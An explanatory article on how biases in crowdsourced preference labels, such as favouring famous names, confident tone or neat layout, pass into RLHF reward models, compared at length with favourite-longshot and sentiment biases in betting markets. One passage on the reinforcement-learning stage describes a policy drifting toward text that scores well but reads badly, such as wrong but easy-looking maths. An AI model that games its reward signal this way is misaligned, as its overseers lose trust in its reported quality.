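# Popularity and salience biases in crowdsourced preference labels

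## How preference labels become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. It suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear. A developer shows a person, called a rater, two answers to the same prompt and records which one the rater chooses. This record is a preference label. The developer uses many thousands of labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The developer then uses the scores to train the language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 with comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

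Raters share some habits of judgement, and many favour familiar names, confident tones or pages that look well organised. These features are salient, meaning that they draw attention or come to mind readily, whatever their merit. Researchers disagree about what happens to these leanings when a developer pools the labels. They may cancel out, like other errors, or they may persist and even grow, because training reinforces whatever scores well. They may also be partly right, since famous answers often deserve their fame. Economists have studied similar leanings in gamblers for decades, with the advantage that every bet has a known result.

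### One comparison, from prompt to score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an Italian town that has Renaissance architecture, is on a railway line and isn't too crowded. A rater compares two answers, Mantua and Florence. Mantua fits the request better, but the rater picks Florence because they have heard of it.

The rater may well have marked a five-point or eight-point scale that runs from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep its direction, so each record in the dataset has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but no reason for the choice. The label only ranks one answer above the other, and both may be wrong.

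The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, to which the developer adds a small layer that outputs a single number. To connect these numbers with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The probability depends only on the gap between them, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%.

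Suppose the half-trained reward model gives Mantua a score of 1.2 and Florence 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks Mantua. Our rater picked Florence, which had a 27% chance. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice. Here it is 1.31; it would have been 0.31 if the rater had picked Mantua. Training lowers the penalty by raising Florence's score and lowering Mantua's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability of the choice the rater did not make, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one.

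Now suppose that 60% of raters would pick Florence, and let P be the reward model's current probability of that choice. Each Florence label raises Florence's score relative to Mantua's in proportion to 1 − P, and each Mantua label lowers it in proportion to P. These effects balance when 0.6 × (1 − P) = 0.4 × P, so P = 0.6 and Florence is ahead by 0.41 points. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook that covers the same training method, gives the general result that training adjusts the reward model's win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human data. A perfectly trained reward model therefore gives the majority's choice a higher score, regardless of why the raters chose it.

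Real datasets seldom hold hundreds of votes on one pair. A pair often gets a single label, and training averages across prompts instead. If raters pick the famous town, novel or economist a little too often, the reward model can learn to score famous names highly, even on prompts no rater has seen. This bias is not visible in the score, because a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and much else into one number, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* stresses, and a reader cannot tell how much each contributed.

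### From scores to a trained policy

The policy is the language model that the developer wants to improve. In the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF, which does not involve raters, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Without a constraint, the policy drifts towards text that scores well but reads badly. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches an extremely wrong answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have shifted from the starting model's. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.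 In the ideal case, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

*RLBFF* (2025), which presents a training method built on yes-or-no judgements, tried β values of 0.01 and 0.05 when training its policy and got better results with 0.01. That figure means little without the scale of the reward scores, because doubling both the scores and β would leave the trained policy unchanged.

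Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it replaces each answer's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that such methods capture equivalent preference relationships from the data. Removing the reward model therefore does not protect against a bias already in the labels.

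In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model's weights. With a larger n, the scores have more influence over what the user reads because there are more answers to select from.

### Noise and shared bias

A simple model of the rater makes it easier to see which mistakes matter. Let the score in a rater's head be

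score = q + w × f + e

where q is the answer's quality, f is some surface feature, w is the weight that raters on average give to that feature, and e is an error peculiar to this rater on this answer. In the Italian example let f be fame, with Florence at 1 and Mantua at 0. Mantua is better by 0.5 in quality, and w is 0.9. On average, then, Florence comes out ahead by 0.4. If the difference between a rater's two errors follows the logistic curve that underlies the Bradley–Terry formula, 60% of raters pick Florence.

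The error e is noise that differs from rater to rater, so it averages out as labels accumulate. Differences in taste around the average weight also partly cancel, because some raters love famous cities and others avoid them. The average weight itself is a bias the raters share, so it does not cancel. With eleven raters, the majority picks Florence, the worse answer, about 75% of the time. With 101 raters, it does so about 98% of the time. If w were zero, adding raters would instead favor Mantua, which would win 62% of individual votes and almost every large poll.

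The choices show only the total, a lead of 0.4 for Florence. That total could combine a fame effect of 0.9 favoring Florence with a quality gap of 0.5 favoring the other suggestion. It could also mean that fame has no effect and Florence is the better suggestion by 0.4. The labels would look the same in both cases, so calling the preference for Florence a bias requires outside information about quality. Much of the later dispute stems from this ambiguity.

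Fame bias means favouring an answer because it names or resembles something well known. Confidence bias means favouring an answer because it sounds sure, whatever its accuracy. For example, one answer to the question of when the potato reached Ireland might be "in 1588" and another "probably in the late sixteenth century; no record fixes the year". The second is more accurate, but a rater in a hurry may well prefer the first. Surface appeal covers length, layout, tone and similar features that attract a rater without making an answer more correct. Two answers on descaling a kettle might recommend the same vinegar and the same waiting time, one in two plain sentences and the other under three headings with a cheerful tip at the end. If raters reliably pick the second, they are choosing it for the headings, or possibly because its instructions are easier to follow.

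### Who supplies the labels in 2026

Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert's chapter on preference data. A developer signs a contract with a vendor, agrees on detailed written instructions and receives labels in weekly batches. A smaller contract costs around $500,000 and may run for six weeks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, describes data-work platforms whose workers do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. A developer that pays raters can instruct them to check facts or disregard length, though they may not manage to comply.

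Visitors to public comparison sites are unpaid and get no such instructions. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports more than 82 million votes in total and over 10 million visitors a month. It marks a revenue milestone that The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* reported in June 2026. Arena uses the votes mainly to rank models, but it also sells AI developers analyses of visitors' feedback to help them improve their models, a service it announced in LMArena's *New Product*. Visitors' preferences can therefore influence training indirectly. Researchers know little about who votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a release of about 136,000 Arena votes from April to July 2025, in which the prompt's language was the only information available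 for grouping voters.

The French government runs a similar site. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected more than 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. Its users are unpaid and need no account, and many are in schools and universities. The site publishes its votes, and 32% of the 25 people who answered a survey after requesting the data said they mostly used it to train models. Both sites hide the models' names until the visitor has voted. This keeps a famous brand from influencing the vote, but voters can still be swayed by a famous name inside the answer.

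Ordinary chatbot users also leave feedback, either by choosing between two versions of an answer or by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down. A thumbs up or down rates a single answer, so it is not strictly a preference label, but some training methods can use it. Lambert notes that some companies train directly on users' choices between answers, while others use them only to compare models.

The cheapest labels come from model judges, which are language models that replace human raters. Lambert puts the cost of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a model judge's label at less than a cent. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a large language model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that model judges' preferences differ substantially from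 people's, and that in some datasets the judges respond to superficial features such as an answer's length or the year of the works it cites.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while labels from models have low noise and high bias. In the rater model above, a model judge has a small e and possibly a large w, and buying more of its labels will not correct that bias. Human data has low bias only relative to model labels, however. Lambert warns in the same book that flattery, wordiness and formatting habits all get into human preference data and pass from there into finished models.

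### Odds, margins and point spreads

Gamblers' judgements also end up as a single number, the price of a bet. Decimal odds state the total payout per unit staked. At odds of 1.50 on a basketball team, a £10 bet returns £15 if the team wins, so the bettor breaks even if it wins two times in three. This break-even rate is called the implied probability and equals one divided by the odds, or 66.7% here. If the opponents' odds are 2.60, their implied probability is 38.5%. The two add up to 105.1%, and the excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin, the charge for taking bets. Dividing both figures by 1.051 gives estimates of 63.4% and 36.6%, assuming the bookmaker spreads the margin evenly over the two teams.

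A bookmaker can also offset a mismatch between teams with a point spread, the margin the favourite must beat for a bet on it to pay. At a spread of 6.5, a bet on the favourite pays if the team wins by seven or more. Otherwise, a bet on the other team pays. Both bets can then carry nearly the same odds, typically about 1.91, and bettors judge whether the favourite will beat the spread rather than which team will win.

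A betting price of this kind combines judgements. Bookmakers open with their own estimate and can adjust it as money comes in. In a pool system, common at racetracks, the division of the money sets the price. If 60% of the pool backs one horse, its implied probability is 60%, ignoring the operator's cut. The reward model uses the same arithmetic, since Florence's 0.41-point lead from 60% of raters is the natural logarithm of 60-to-40 odds.

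Betting prices weigh opinions by money, so one £1,000 bet matters as much as a hundred £10 bets, whereas a label usually counts once. Bettors, unlike raters, also lose money when they are wrong. A bettor who thinks the crowd overrates a famous team can bet against it, which pulls the price back and is profitable if the bettor is right often enough to cover the margin. Raters who think others overrate Florence have no way to correct this beyond adding a single vote each for Mantua.

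## What betting markets show about favourites and popular teams

Economists have documented two distortions in betting that are easy to confuse. In the favourite–longshot bias, bets on unlikely winners lose more per unit staked than bets on likely ones. Sentiment bias is a distortion of prices or wagers caused by attachment to popular teams or players. Popular teams are often favourites because they can afford better players, but a famous club having a bad season may be a longshot with many loyal backers.

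Sentiment bias resembles a rater's liking for Florence more closely than the favourite–longshot bias does. The favourite–longshot bias is useful because economists have argued for decades about whether it comes from people's mistakes, their tastes or the way a market combines their opinions, and the same question arises for preference labels.

### The favourite–longshot bias

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used records of all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, backing horses at random lost 23%, and backing horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%. A winning bet at 100/1 returns 101 times the stake, including the stake itself, so a 61% loss at those odds means that the horse wins about once in 259 starts, although the odds imply once in 101.

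The same pattern appears in 2.7 million Australian starts and 380,000 British ones, even though American tracks pool bets and British bookmakers set their own odds. Exceptions are rare, but Snowberg and Wolfers mention two studies, of races in Hong Kong and Japan, that found no such bias.

One explanation is that bettors love risk. They know the horse wins once in 259 starts but accept the poor return for the chance of a huge payout. Another is that they misjudge small probabilities and treat a 1-in-259 chance as if it were 1 in 101. Both kinds of bettor would accept the same odds on the same horse, so no amount of data on simple win bets can distinguish the two explanations.

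Snowberg and Wolfers separated them with compound bets such as the exacta, which pays only if the bettor names the first and second horses in the right order. Suppose horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1. Ignoring the track's cut, these odds imply chances of 20% and 10%. A bettor who judges the race in two steps gives A a 20% chance of winning, and then, if A wins, gives B 10 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or a 12.5% chance of coming second. Multiplying the two gives 2.5%, or odds of 39/1. The reverse order, with B first, gives 10% times 22.2%, or odds of 44/1. The average exacta odds for such pairs in the racing data were 39/1 and 44/1.

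A risk-loving bettor would see the exacta as a single bet with a very small chance of a very large payout, so it should be as overpriced as any other longshot. The risk-love theory therefore predicts shorter odds than the two-step calculation. Snowberg and Wolfers estimated both theories from win bets alone, then used them to predict the prices of exactas, quinellas (the first two horses in either order) and trifectas (the first three in exact order).

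| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, risk-love | Average error, misjudged probability | How often misjudged probability came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The misjudgement theory did better than the risk-love theory in each comparison, though only narrowly for quinellas, and its average error of 57% on trifectas leaves much unexplained. A stricter test used each theory to predict, from exacta and quinella prices, which of the top two horses had finished first. Over 60,288 races, the misjudgement theory's predictions were positively correlated with the actual results, while the risk-love theory's were negatively correlated.

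The result supports the idea that bettors misjudge the chance of each stage of the race separately, then multiply those chances. It counts against both risk-love and the idea that bettors misjudge the combined chance directly, because both would lead to the same exacta prices.

### How disagreement alone can bias a price

Both of these theories give the typical bettor either a taste for risk or a faulty sense of probability. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, derives the same pattern from gamblers who have neither trait and whose estimates differ but are correct on average.

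Suppose the favourite has an 80% chance of winning, and gamblers' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 75% and 85%. Bookmakers compete for customers and need 5% of the stakes for costs and profit. A bookmaker that didn't mind risk would offer decimal odds of 1.19 on the favourite and 4.75 on the longshot. Both bets would lose 5% on average, so there would be no favourite–longshot bias.

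However, many more gamblers back the longshot than the favourite. Gamblers will back the favourite at 1.19 only if they put its chance of winning above 84.2%, and about 8% do. They will back the longshot at 4.75 only if they put the favourite's chance below 78.9%, and about 39% do. The bookmaker's margin has deterred most people who would have backed the favourite, and the bookmaker now faces a very large payout if the longshot wins.

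A cautious bookmaker will shorten the longshot's odds and lengthen the favourite's. To make the same profit whichever side wins, it would offer 1.23 on the favourite and 4.18 on the longshot. Bets on the favourite then lose 1.6% on average and bets on the longshot lose 16.4%. Whelan calculates that bookmakers with ordinary risk aversion would set odds close to these. The model's curve of losses closely resembles the one he finds in 56,004 professional tennis matches from 2011 to June 2022.

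This doesn't refute Snowberg and Wolfers, because American racetracks have no bookmaker whose caution could matter. The economist Mukhtar Ali showed in 1977 that disagreement can also bias a pool, but Snowberg and Wolfers list his model among those that their compound-bet results count against. Most likely, different markets show the same pattern for different reasons. Whelan's model is useful to anyone who combines judgements because it shows that a market can turn individual errors into a biased price even when those errors average out to zero.

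### Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction markets offer a newer test without a bookmaker. On Kalshi, a licensed American exchange, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 5 cents implies a 5% chance. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 prices on 46,282 contracts between 2021 and April 2025. Contracts with higher prices won more often, and prices became more accurate as the closing date approached. But people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

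Small errors in probability can cause these large losses. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is off by only two percentage points, but its buyers lose 40% of their money on average.

Every Kalshi trade has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. Takers lost 31% on the average contract and makers lost 10%, but cheap contracts did worst for both. Bürgi and colleagues can explain the gap between takers and makers through disagreement, because people with more extreme beliefs are more willing to accept somebody else's price. To explain why makers also lose on longshots, they have to assume that traders slightly overestimate small probabilities. Whelan found a similar pattern in football bets on Betfair Exchange, where customers also bet against one another. His disagreement model fitted betting before a match and in its early stages, but later in the match even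 makers lost heavily on longshots.

Heavy trading did not remove the bias on Kalshi, even though every mispriced contract gives traders a chance to profit. Bürgi and colleagues split the contracts into fifths by trading volume and found the bias in every fifth. It was somewhat stronger in the least-traded fifth, but among the others it did not shrink as volume grew. Contracts with the largest average transactions had a stronger bias than those with smaller ones.

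The bias looked weaker in the first months of 2025 than in 2024, and Whelan predicts in his *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that such biases will decline. Part of the change may reflect a different mix of bets, because Kalshi began taking sports bets in January 2025.

Sports are indeed the odd case on Polymarket, another large prediction market where people trade with one another in the same way.

 

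*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Bets on longshots lost money and bets on favourites made money in politics and cryptocurrency markets, but bets on sports longshots made a profit.

The average return on longshots, meaning purchases below 10 cents, depends on the weighting. They lost 19.3% when weighted by money, although the margin of error includes zero, and 6.3% when each contract counted equally. Polymarket groups related contracts under one event. The 2024 presidential election, for example, had a separate contract for each candidate. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted each event equally, longshots gained 4.1%. Longshot returns tended to be poor in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most longshot money.

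Other studies of these exchanges also give reasons not to rely on a single average. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that the accuracy of prices on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject, the time left and the size of the trade. In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades were associated with more compressed prices. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that pooling cheap and expensive temperature contracts can hide errors that run in opposite directions.

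Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also looked for a group of bettors who habitually lost. The tenth of accounts with the strongest record of buying longshots made 26.6% of the following month's low-price purchases, but their returns were about the same as other longshot buyers'. Losses appeared at every level of experience. These results give developers little reason to expect that removing a few bad raters would cure a similar bias in preference labels.

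### Popular teams and the people who back them

Most betting studies have data only on prices, which makes it hard to know what bettors preferred. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, also had data on the bets, with 19,770 picks by 285 people who each paid $250 to enter a contest on the 2001–02 season of American football's National Football League (NFL). Contestants picked five games a week against the point spread, which is meant to make the favourite and the underdog equally safe bets.

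The contestants nevertheless picked favourites 60.6% of the time, and 68.2% when the favourite was the visiting team. Three-quarters of them chose favourites more often than underdogs, so the preference was widespread. It was also a financial mistake, because over 21 seasons and 4,793 games, favourites beat the spread only 48.2% of the time, and visiting favourites only 46.7%.

Bettors' choices also depended on the team's identity, not only on whether it was the favourite. After allowing for the spread and the week of the season, Levitt found that Green Bay, Kansas City, New Orleans, Oakland and San Francisco attracted the most bettors. Chicago and Pittsburgh, though well known, were among the five that attracted the fewest.

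Levitt argues that bookmakers left the money uneven, instead of moving the spread to balance it, because they earn more that way. A bettor typically risks $110 to win $100, so if half of all bets lose, a bookmaker makes $500 on every hundred bets. If 63% of bets are on favourites, and the bookmaker sets the spread so that favourites beat it only 48% of the time, about 50.5% of bets lose and the profit rises to about $609. Levitt estimates that the actual distortion of the spread increased gross profits by 23%.

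Bookmakers can tilt the spread against favourites only so far. A bettor who wins 52.4% of the time breaks even, so if favourites beat the spread less than 47.6% of the time, anyone could profit by always backing underdogs. Bookmakers seem to have gone about as far as that limit. They went slightly past it with visiting favourites, and a bettor who had bet against every visiting favourite for two decades would have made a small profit.

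Forrest and Simmons (2008), in *Sentiment in the betting market on Spanish football*, report that Avery and Chevalier's 1999 study of NFL betting found abnormally high losses on bets on a group of teams labelled glamorous. Feddersen, Humphreys and Soebbing (2018) found a similar result for basketball in *Sentiment Bias in National Basketball Association Betting*. They studied more than 32,000 games between 1981 and 2012, and measured popularity by how full a team's arena was and how many all-star votes its players received. Bookmakers charged more for bets on popular home teams, but the price difference was too small to give bettors higher returns.

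In European football the effect runs the other way. Forrest and Simmons studied 1,510 matches in Spain's top division from 2001 to 2005, using the difference in the two clubs' average home attendance to measure their relative support. After allowing for the odds and home advantage, they found that each additional 10,000 spectators in this difference was associated with a chance of winning about two percentage points higher than the odds implied, so backers of big clubs were getting a better deal. In 907 Scottish matches the figure was about five points.

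The advantage continued into the next Spanish season, which Forrest and Simmons had left out of their estimates. A bettor who backed every club with at least 20,000 more supporters than its opponent would have lost 2.3%, compared with about 16% for random bets. That strategy involved only 70 bets, so the exact figure is partly due to luck.

Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2011), in *Sentimental Preferences and the Organizational Regime of Betting Markets*, also found better odds for more popular clubs in a much larger sample of more than 16,000 English matches. The effect was stronger at weekends, when fans have more time to bet.

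### Why popularity can raise or lower the odds

A bookmaker can offer worse odds on a popular team to earn more from each loyal fan's bet, or better odds to attract more fans. Suppose the team has exactly a 50% chance of winning. The bookmaker keeps an average of 10p from each £1 bet at odds of 1.80, and 5p at 1.90. If 100 fans will each bet £1 at either odds, the bookmaker earns an average of £10 by offering 1.80 and only £5 by offering 1.90. But if the better odds bring in 300 fans, it earns £15. Even when fans are equally devoted, the most profitable odds depend on how readily they shop around.

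Forrest and Simmons think this explains the difference between the continents. When the American studies were done, nearly all Las Vegas bookmakers used the same agency to set their odds, so bettors had little to gain from comparing them. European fans could compare several online bookmakers in seconds. Forrest and Simmons also consider whether European bookmakers underrate big clubs, but they doubt it because other research had found that football odds forecast results at least as well as a sophisticated statistical model.

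Braun and Kvasnicka, in *Against All Odds?*, model two kinds of fan. Fans with a perception bias overrate their team's chances, and a bookmaker does best by giving them worse odds. Fans with a loyalty bias may judge the chances correctly but refuse to bet against their own team. If the odds are poor, they don't bet at all. The bookmaker may therefore offer them better or worse odds, depending on how many would stop betting.

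They collected odds from bookmakers in twelve European countries on 218 qualifying matches for the 2008 European Championship. This let them compare the odds that bookmakers in a national team's own country offered on it with the odds offered abroad for the same match. Most of the countries showed a systematic difference, but its direction varied.

Bettors can also strongly favour one side without biasing the price. Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2016), in *Does Bettor Sentiment Affect Bookmaker Pricing?*, studied bets on whether a football match would have more than 2.5 goals. In an average match, over 80% of the money was on a high score, which is more fun to cheer for. Yet neither side of the bet gave systematically better returns. Flepp and colleagues suggest that bookmakers could not exploit this preference because customers could easily compare prices.

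Someone who saw only those odds would have concluded that the crowd had no leaning, and someone who saw only the Spanish odds might have concluded that bettors undervalued famous clubs. A bookmaker's price does not directly show what the crowd believes, because it combines the bookmaker's own forecast, customers' preferences and competitors' behaviour, so counts of bets are better evidence of the crowd's beliefs.

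### Does a larger crowd lean less?

Shank (2019), in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, found that the share of wagers on the favourite rises as more people bet. If bettors' leanings were mostly noise, that share should not rise with the size of the crowd.

The simple rater model doesn't explain this, because in that model the share that picks Florence stays at 60% however many raters there are. For the share to rise, something else must differ between small and large crowds. Perhaps popular games attract casual bettors who like favourites more than the regulars do. Games that draw large crowds may also tend to have an appealing favourite. Shank's result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that adding bettors to a given game would increase the bias.

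The contestants may have had some insight into particular games despite their general error about favourites. Levitt expected 49.45% of their picks to win if popularity carried no information about individual games, given the spreads and the contestants' preference for favourites. In fact, 50.1% won. Picks that were more popular than others of the same type also won slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

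### How far the comparison with labels goes

Bettors' tendency to pick favourites and popular teams is more relevant to labelling than the favourite–longshot bias, because it concerns which of two options people pick when the options are about equally good. The favourite–longshot bias has no obvious counterpart in labelling, since a rater who compares Mantua with Florence sees no odds and cannot win a larger payout by choosing the less likely answer.

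Levitt's contest most closely resembles preference labelling because each pick was a choice between two sides and all picks counted equally. A reward model trained on the contestants' picks would score the favourite about 0.43 points higher, close to Florence's lead of 0.41. In football, we can check that lead against the results, which show that the favourite did not deserve it.

Preference labels usually lack that check, because nothing like a game's final score settles which of two explanations is clearer or which town better suits a traveller. Some labels do concern matters that a developer can verify, such as a sum, a date or whether a program runs, and there the developer could count how often the popular choice was wrong, as Levitt did. For the rest, a developer cannot separate fame from quality using the labels alone.

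Evidence on whether financial stakes reduce bias is mixed, so labels aren't necessarily more biased than bets just because bettors lose money on their mistakes and raters don't. Contestants still preferred favourites when money was at stake, and large transactions on Kalshi were no less biased than small ones. Betting also has its own sources of distortion. A Barcelona fan may enjoy betting on Barcelona even at poor odds, while few raters are that attached to an answer about descaling a kettle.

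The other difference is that an informed bettor can profit from correcting the crowd's errors. This possibility limits how far bookmakers can distort a price, even if few bettors ever act on it. Levitt found no evidence that any of his contestants could consistently beat the spread, and concluded that the bookmakers were the better forecasters. A labelling project has nobody to correct the crowd's errors unless the developer takes on that role.

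## The view that individual errors cancel when labels are combined

Betting markets can rely on informed bettors to correct some of the crowd's mistakes. Optimists about preference labels think a developer can often do without such correction, because most labeling mistakes are individual slips that cancel out in large numbers. One rater might misread the prompt, and another might reject an answer that recommends Mantua because of a bad holiday there. They argue that these mistakes push the reward model in no particular direction, while the merits of the better answer influence nearly every rater a little.

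This view can hold even when raters often disagree. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research ideas written by language models. Experts who judged the same pair agreed on its overall quality only 56.8% of the time. But when the researchers recalculated the final ranking from random halves of the panel, the new rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. A stable ranking can still be wrong, so supporters of this view also need a reason to think that the combined judgments are correct.

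### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a reason for this view in 1785. His theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If voters err independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and this likelihood approaches 100% as the group grows (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2021, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems).

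Suppose each rater is right 55% of the time. With three raters, all of them are right with probability 0.55³, or 16.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8%. The majority is therefore right 57.5% of the time. This rises to 63% with 11 raters, about 84% with 101, and over 99.9% with 1,001.

Accuracy improves with more raters because chance variation shrinks relative to their small advantage. With 101 raters, the expected number of correct votes is about five above half, and the standard deviation is also about five, so ordinary bad luck can produce a wrong majority. With 1,001 raters, the expected surplus is 50 votes and the standard deviation is only 16.

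Experts may do much better than 55%. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 0.714 gives p = 0.83, and a majority of three such experts would be right 92% of the time. However, this calculation assumes independent errors, and experts who made the same mistakes would also agree.

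*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's original assumptions as equal competence, better-than-even reliability, independence, exactly two options and a choice from every voter. Preference labels meet some of these only roughly. Raters compare two answers, but many decline to choose. *ResponseRank* (2025), which left out very long texts, reports that about 26% of labels are ties in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons. Raters also differ in competence, but Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the group's members are competent on average.

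The theorem also requires a correct answer. A fact about users' preferences may be enough, such as which of two responses most users would find more helpful, provided that fact doesn't depend on the vote itself. The raters must also all be answering the same question. If some judge accuracy and others judge friendliness, their majority is poor evidence about either.

### Averages and the value of different raters

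A reward model often has only one label per pair, so there is no majority to count, but errors can still cancel through averaging. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the sum of n errors has variance nσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error, falls in proportion to 1/√n. If one rater is typically off by 2 points on a ten-point scale, the average of 100 such raters' scores is typically off by 0.2.

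Random mistakes affect the reward model's scores, but they are fairly harmless. Suppose careful raters would choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, and one label in five is reversed at random. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the labels. Its lead in the reward model shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75, but it stays ahead. Random reversals would have to affect half of the labels to erase the lead.

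Collecting more labels from the same rater can average out careless slips, but not personal biases. A rater who prefers famous cities will bring that preference to every label. Combining labels from many raters might cancel the bias if some of them prefer obscure towns.

Let B² be the variance of personal biases between raters, R the number of raters, S² the variance of the remaining noise and N the total number of labels. If every rater supplies the same number of labels and the biases average zero across the population, the variance of the average error is

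B²/R + S²/N

If B = 1, S = 2 and the budget is 1,000 labels, the typical error with ten raters is 0.32, nearly all of it from their personal biases. With 1,000 raters who supply one label each, the error falls to 0.07.

Preference datasets differ greatly in how many conversations each person contributes. Anthropic's HH dataset has 338,704 conversations from 143 people, an average of almost 2,400 each, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). By January 2024, Arena had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people, an average of fewer than three each. But a large group of raters is not necessarily varied, and Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

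Dietrich and Spiekermann treat diversity as independence between judgements, not variation in ability. Two equally good raters are more useful together if they reach their answers in different ways. In rare cases, their errors may be negatively correlated. A developer could get more cancellation by pairing a rater who likes long answers with one who dislikes them than by picking two raters at random.

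### Giving better raters more weight

Adding different raters can make the combined labels less accurate if the new raters are much worse judges. If an expert who is right 90% of the time joins two people who are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among the three is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the expert alone. But it is hard to find out who the expert is without an answer key.

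*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) solved a version of this problem for medical records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the patient's true response. The procedure can start with the majority's choice as a provisional answer to each item. It estimates how often each rater matches the provisional answers, then re-estimates the answers with more weight on the reliable raters. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, so a narrow vote counts as weaker evidence about the raters than a lopsided one.

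*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that the fitted model amounts to a weighted vote. In the simplest version, with two equally likely options, a rater with accuracy p has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). A rater who guesses has zero weight, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other option.

Suppose five raters with estimated accuracies of 80%, 70%, 70%, 55% and 55% compare Mantua and Florence. Their weights are 1.39, 0.85, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.20. The 80% rater and one of the 70% raters choose Mantua, for a total of 2.23. The other three choose Florence, for a total of 1.25. Mantua wins the weighted vote despite losing the simple majority, and its estimated chance of being better is 73%.

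The full method is more flexible because it allows different error rates for different true answers, but *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that it often overfits small datasets. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), Dawid–Skene does better than majority voting when a few experts are working among many spammers. It does worse when raters are experts on only one of two types of item, because it gives them too much weight on the other type. This could easily happen when a developer mixes programming and travel questions.

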